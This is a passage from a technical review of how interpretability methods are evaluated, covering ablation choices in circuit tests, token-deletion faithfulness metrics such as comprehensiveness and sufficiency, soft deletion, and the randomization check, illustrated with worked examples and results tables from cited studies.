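Here integrated gradients on inputs does no better than ordinary gradients, although its average CPR is much higher in the pretrained models. Exact patching does worse than chance, ranking a true edge above a false one only 28 per cent of the time. Noise from a small sample would pull the score towards 0.5, so something systematic must have pushed it lower. The cause could be redundancy or the way the scoring handles negative edges, but this result is not enough to tell which.

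Results from one small model aren't enough to rank the methods. This model's training also imposes a tidy circuit, whereas a language model may spread the same function over heads that can take over for one another. A method could therefore do well here and still fail on the cases of compensation described earlier.

No one knows the true circuit in a trained language model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) treats a proposed circuit as a statistical hypothesis and tests whether it preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. Circuits built into a model by design met these criteria, while those that researchers had found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

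### How the choice of ablation changes the score

A circuit test has to put something in place of the edges it disables, and the choice affects the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six decisions behind every such test:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace whole components, edges or complete paths
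- what replacement to use, such as zero, an average or an activation from another prompt
- whether to replace activations at every token or only at some
- whether to start from the clean prompt or the corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made all six decisions the same way. In the original work on the names task, researchers described a circuit of edges but tested it by replacing whole components. An edge test is stricter because a component in the circuit passes its output only along the selected edges.

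The starting prompt matters for a similar reason. If the experimenter runs the clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If the experimenter instead runs the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's components, their clean outputs also travel along edges outside the circuit. The circuit may then appear sufficient because those edges contributed to the result.

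The corrupted prompt also determines what the circuit has to do. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to a third name, both prompts still mention Mary and John at the start. The replaced edges still supply these names, so the circuit only has to work out which one to choose. If the corrupted prompt changes all the names, the circuit also has to carry the correct name to the output, and may need edges that the first test did not require.

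The choice of formula can also change the faithfulness score. The original study of the names task divided the circuit's margin by the full model's margin. The normalized formula first subtracts the empty circuit's margin from both. If the full model has a margin of 3 and the circuit has 1.5, the original formula gives 50 per cent. If the corrupted prompt reverses the right answer, so that the empty circuit has a margin of −3, the normalized formula gives 4.5/6, or 75 per cent, for the same circuit.

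Miller and colleagues conclude that published faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits themselves. *MIB* avoids part of this problem by testing every method the same way, always replacing edges with activations from a counterfactual prompt, but its rankings are still specific to that test. EAP's circuits had a better CMD in all eleven settings when EAP also used counterfactual activations to score the edges than when it used averages. On CPR, however, averages did better on the names task in Qwen-2.5 (0.71 against 0.26) and Llama-3.1 (0.98 against 0.85). Using the same kind of replacement for scoring and testing usually helps, so part of a high score may come from the match.

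## Tests that delete input tokens

Researchers use circuit tests to evaluate scores for components. To evaluate scores for input tokens, they usually delete the tokens in order of importance and measure how much the output drops. Deleting several tokens together can reveal joint effects that leave-one-out misses, but it also gives the model text unlike its training data.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

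The standard measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, adapted from earlier work for a benchmark of text classifiers. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the model's predicted class on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of tokens that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

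Comprehensiveness is high when removing the selected tokens greatly lowers the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency is low when the selected tokens alone preserve the prediction, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

Most attribution methods score every token instead of selecting a set. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the drops. Edin and colleagues delete the tokens one after another until none is left, and express the average drop as a share of the original output:

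$$\frac{1}{N f(x)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big( f(x) - f(x \setminus \text{top } k) \big)$$

For sufficiency, they start from the bottom of the ranking.

Suppose a classifier scores the review "a dull and tedious film". It starts from a probability of 0.50 that the review is negative, adds 0.40 if the text contains at least one of "dull" and "tedious", and adds 0.05 for "film". The full text gets 0.95. Leave-one-out gives "dull" and "tedious" scores of zero, because deleting one leaves the other to add the same 0.40, and gives "film" 0.05. The table shows the probability as tokens are deleted in two orders. The order in the lower row follows the leave-one-out scores, with ties broken by reading order.

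| Order of deletion | Full text | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, tedious, film, a, and | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| film, a, dull, and, tedious | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

By Edin and colleagues' formula, the upper ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.37 and a sufficiency of 0.12, while the leave-one-out ranking has 0.14 and 0.26. Cumulative deletion reveals the joint effect of the two words, as joint ablation did for the two interchangeable keys, but the probability falls early only if the ranking puts both words near the top.

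Sufficiency alone may not show that an explanation has left out a relevant word. An explanation that selects only "dull" has a sufficiency of 0.05, the same as one that selects both words, but its comprehensiveness is 0 rather than 0.40.

### Gradient methods on seven language models

Edin and colleagues compared gradient-based methods on seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets covering yes/no questions, fact-checking, sentiment and hate speech. DeepLIFT, one of these methods, compares each activation with a reference activation and passes the differences back through the network. The table lists comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, averaged over the datasets and models. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma.

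| Method | Five Llama and Qwen models | Two Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.11 / 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.43 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 / 0.39 | not available |
| GIM | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.12 |

On the Llama and Qwen models, AttnLRP and GIM are far ahead of the older methods and close to each other. GIM has higher comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, AttnLRP in nine, and they tie in four. AttnLRP comes close to GIM's comprehensiveness even though it uses the ordinary softmax derivative, which doesn't correct for attention self-repair.

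Integrated gradients failed almost completely in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where its comprehensiveness was at most 0.03 on five of the six datasets. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) offers a possible reason. Near the start of the integration path, the embeddings are unlike any real text and the gradients are large, so this part dominates the total. Language models also tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of their content, and integrated gradients then gives those tokens most of the credit. *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that the method performs poorly for language models in general, but on Gemma it was the best of the three older methods.

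Edin and colleagues left out perturbation methods because these methods take too much compute. The BoolQ passages average 1,184 tokens, so leave-one-out would need over a thousand forward passes for a typical passage. The comparison therefore can't show whether perturbation methods would have done better.

### How much the softmax correction contributes

Edin and colleagues repeated the deletion tests on five of the models, each time leaving out one of GIM's three changes to the backward pass. The results are averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

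| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the flattened softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen layer normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Removing the softmax correction lowered comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in four. The change was at most 0.05 in 26 of them. The largest decrease was 0.13, for hate speech in Qwen-2.5-3B, and the largest increase was 0.11, for FEVER in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Removing either of the other changes usually lowered comprehensiveness much more. The exception is Qwen-2.5-3B, where removing frozen layer normalization raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets.

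The softmax correction adds an average of only 0.01, compared with 0.30 from halving. On this evidence, it is hard to accept Edin and colleagues' conclusion that the correction contributes meaningfully, as they say each change does. Self-repair seems to matter much less than double counting for ranking input tokens on these tasks.

This does not mean that self-repair is rare. A token also affects the output through its values, so it can keep a high rank even when the gradient misses its effect through the keys. Halving also gives a path through a query or key half the weight of one through a value, so the softmax correction has less effect. A temperature of 2 may also be too weak a correction.

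Edin and colleagues ran this test on tokens because it takes less compute than a circuit test, and they expect improvements to carry over to circuits. The softmax correction contributed little on tokens but may contribute more on circuits, because most edges in GPT-2 small end in a query or key, and the score of such an edge depends entirely on the gradient through the softmax.

### Perturbation and gradient methods on BERT

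Interest in deletion tests grew partly out of a dispute over attention weights, which many researchers had treated as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with leave-one-out scores and argued that the weights are unreliable guides to what a model uses, because they can change substantially without changing the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues' results agree with this, since on all seven of their datasets, deleting the tokens with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability more than deleting those with the most attention.

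DeYoung and colleagues also tested LIME, a perturbation method that masks many random subsets of the tokens, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses each token's coefficient as its score. In the five-token example, if LIME masks each token half the time and weights every masked copy equally, "film" scores 0.05. "Dull" and "tedious" score 0.20 each, because each matters only when the other is missing. LIME can therefore find the pair that leave-one-out misses.

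On the five datasets where the classifier used BERT, LIME beat simple gradients on both measures. The largest gap was on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where LIME scored 0.44 on comprehensiveness and gradients scored 0.18.

Comparisons with simple gradients favor LIME, because simple gradients are a weak baseline and LIME runs the model many more times. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) offers a fairer comparison. It tests LIME against integrated gradients on BERT, with about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation for each method. LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all five datasets in the main results. Its comprehensiveness averaged 51 percentage points, compared with 22 for integrated gradients.

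### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

Several comparisons on newer models use soft deletion, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, scaled between 0 and 1. Soft sufficiency measures how well the kept tokens preserve the model's output probabilities. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$ and measures how much those output probabilities change. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

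*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of these scores to compare methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The paper's own perturbation method, also called Noiser, adds the same amount of random noise to each token's embedding in turn and records the fall in probability. Occlusion masks tokens or short spans one at a time. The table gives the logarithm of each method's score relative to random attributions, averaged over the models.

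| Method | Factual completion | Long-range agreement | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.52 | 2.58 | 1.89 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Here LIME does worse than all three gradient methods, while occlusion beats them on two of the three tasks. The long-range results probably contain a copying error, since eight of the nine baselines have identical scores in the two Gemma models. Leaving out one of these models does not change the order of occlusion and DeepLIFT.

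A more serious problem is that a method can do well under soft deletion by giving every token a high score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how many words each method kept on average in IMDB film reviews, using Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and did better, at 0.132, because the model saw more of the text.

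Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores five tokens 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.64, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. The rankings agree, but the test keeps 2.2 tokens on average with the first method's scores and 1.56 with the second's. The second scores are the squares of the first, so the correction removes the difference. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

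They applied the corrected test to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. One method they tested was value zeroing, a perturbation method that sets token representations to zero and measures the effect. In both models, its average soft sufficiency was within 0.01 of the best of the four standard gradient methods. On soft comprehensiveness, it nearly tied with the best gradient method in one model, at 0.516 against 0.517, but was well behind in the other, at 0.77 against 0.89. The larger gap comes entirely from BoolQ. On the other four datasets, value zeroing was slightly ahead, at 0.57 against 0.55. ReAGent, which replaces tokens with another language model's suggestions, had a lower average soft sufficiency than all four gradient methods in both models.

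Neither family consistently scores better when the number of words is the same. The corrected test also has weaknesses. On the short film reviews in SST-2, random scores had the highest soft comprehensiveness in one model and the second highest in the other. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' results use the uncorrected scores, so part of Noiser's large lead could come from the number of tokens it keeps or removes.

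Huang and Chan also describe a version of the test that keeps the attention weights from the original text. This version measures what the deleted tokens' value vectors contributed, so it suits methods that treat attention weights as constants. It can't detect tokens that matter only because they change where a head attends.

### When a method resembles the test

A method that scores tokens by deleting them has an advantage in a deletion test, because it has already measured something close to what the test measures. Hase and colleagues tried an extreme case, random search, which tests many random sets of tokens and keeps the one that scores best on the test itself. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points, and a more efficient search did even better. These searches find sets of tokens that have the desired effect when the rest are deleted, but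 random search uses no theory of how the model processes them.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much fitting a method to the test can help. It trains a linear model to predict, from attention weights, how much masking a region of an image lowers the probability of the generated text. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged attention weights scored 0.40 at predicting these effects, while the trained predictor scored 0.72, about the same as AttnLRP's 0.71 and better than the 0.64 of input gradients. Random scores got 0.31, so the useful range is narrow. The predictor is also about a hundred times faster than the gradient methods, which is a good reason to use it. Its score shows that a model can be trained to predict ablation effects from attention weights, but doesn't show that the weights themselves are faithful.

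Gradient methods can have the same kind of advantage. GIM estimates the effect of replacing each token's embedding with that of a whitespace token, and Edin and colleagues' test makes the same replacement. Gradient times input implicitly compares each embedding with zero, so some of GIM's lead over gradient times input may come from the choice of replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods built to satisfy completeness trivially pass a test of completeness.

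Comparing predicted and measured effects token by token avoids having to choose how many tokens to delete. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this for integrated gradients in Gemma-4-E4B and a Qwen3-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The correlation between the scores and the effects of editing tokens was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens score near zero, so noise has more influence. This test still uses the effect of each token individually as its reference, so it would count a correct high score for "dull" or "tedious" as an error.

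### Text the model has never seen

Bastings and Filippova warn that the unusual input, rather than the missing word, may cause the fall in probability. Their warning applies to every test in this section so far. Hase and colleagues find this objection unconvincing for a single trained model. They argue that the cause is not in doubt, because the experimenter removed the tokens and the output changed.

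Their own objection is that the model's response to such text depends on things it did not learn from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. No mask tokens appear in this training, so the classifier's output for one depends largely on factors such as its initial weights. Every importance score includes that arbitrary output, so the explanation partly reflects the random seed, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

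Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on text with missing tokens. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label and 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed. The training lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on text with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens. In ordinary BERT, zeroing embeddings lowered accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10 points more than using a mask token did.

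Training the model on text with tokens deleted reduced LIME's average lead over integrated gradients in comprehensiveness from 29 to 19 points. This suggests that about a third of the original lead depended on the model's unfamiliarity with such text. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain why LIME did better on BERT. However, results from the retrained model may not hold for the original.

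### Changing the way tokens disappear

When retraining is impractical, a researcher can delete tokens in more than one way and see whether the result holds. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other examples, which they call retrieval infill. They measure how much of the prediction survives with

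$$\frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the prediction score on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score after the intervention and $s(\emptyset)$ the score on an empty input. They then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats.

For instance, a film review scores 0.78, the empty input scores 0.50, and an explanation selects the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so the explanation preserves 79 per cent of the prediction. Infilling them instead gives 0.61, so it preserves 39 per cent. The win rate falls from 92 to 68 per cent.

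Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets. For attention weights, changing the operator moved the win rate across their 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 cases. The largest change was in Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where switching from deletion to infill reversed which explanation looked more faithful. Attention's win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent, while the rate for gradients barely changed, from 83.7 to 83.4 per cent.

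The direction of the change depends partly on text length. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts and infill on long IMDB reviews, perhaps because deleting 80 per cent of a long review leaves very little normal text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also advises comparing deletion scores only under identical perturbations.

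Under deletion, 18 of the 56 explanations, mostly gradient-based ones, did worse than random tokens. A raw comprehensiveness score can hide this, since removing almost anything may damage the output. In a separate test on steps of written reasoning, one configuration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19 per cent. Infill has its own bias because the replacement tokens may carry information about the label, although Basu and Chakraborty filter out the most obvious cases. They did not test any perturbation methods, so their results do not show how the choice of operator affects the comparison between perturbation-based and gradient-based methods.

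### Retraining after deletion

ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids unfamiliar text in another way. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring tokens from the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted tokens held information that the new model could not find in the remaining tokens.

This differs from asking what the original model used. Suppose "dull" and "tedious" always appear together, but the original model relies only on "dull". A correct explanation credits only "dull". After "dull" is deleted, the new model learns to use "tedious" and remains accurate, so the correct explanation appears to have failed.

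A recursive version recalculates the scores after each round of retraining. In the example, the new model's explanation selects "tedious", the next round deletes that word too, and accuracy finally falls. This deals with the redundancy, but the result now applies to a sequence of models, each with its own explanation. Both versions evaluate explanations over a whole dataset, so they can't show whether an explanation of one prediction is faithful.

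### Randomizing the parameters

A different check leaves the text alone and replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, often one layer at a time. If the scores explain what the model learned, they should change when the weights do. If they stay almost the same, they probably depend more on the input or the architecture than on the learned weights. For instance, a method that scored words by their length would fail this check because its scores would not change at all.

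The randomization check can rule out such a method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful. Leave-one-out passes because randomizing the weights changes the outputs it compares, yet it still assigns zero to both "dull" and "tedious" in the original classifier. Ordinary gradients would also change with the weights, even though they underestimate the query in the head with two interchangeable keys. Since both methods depend on the learned model, the check can't determine which is more faithful to it.
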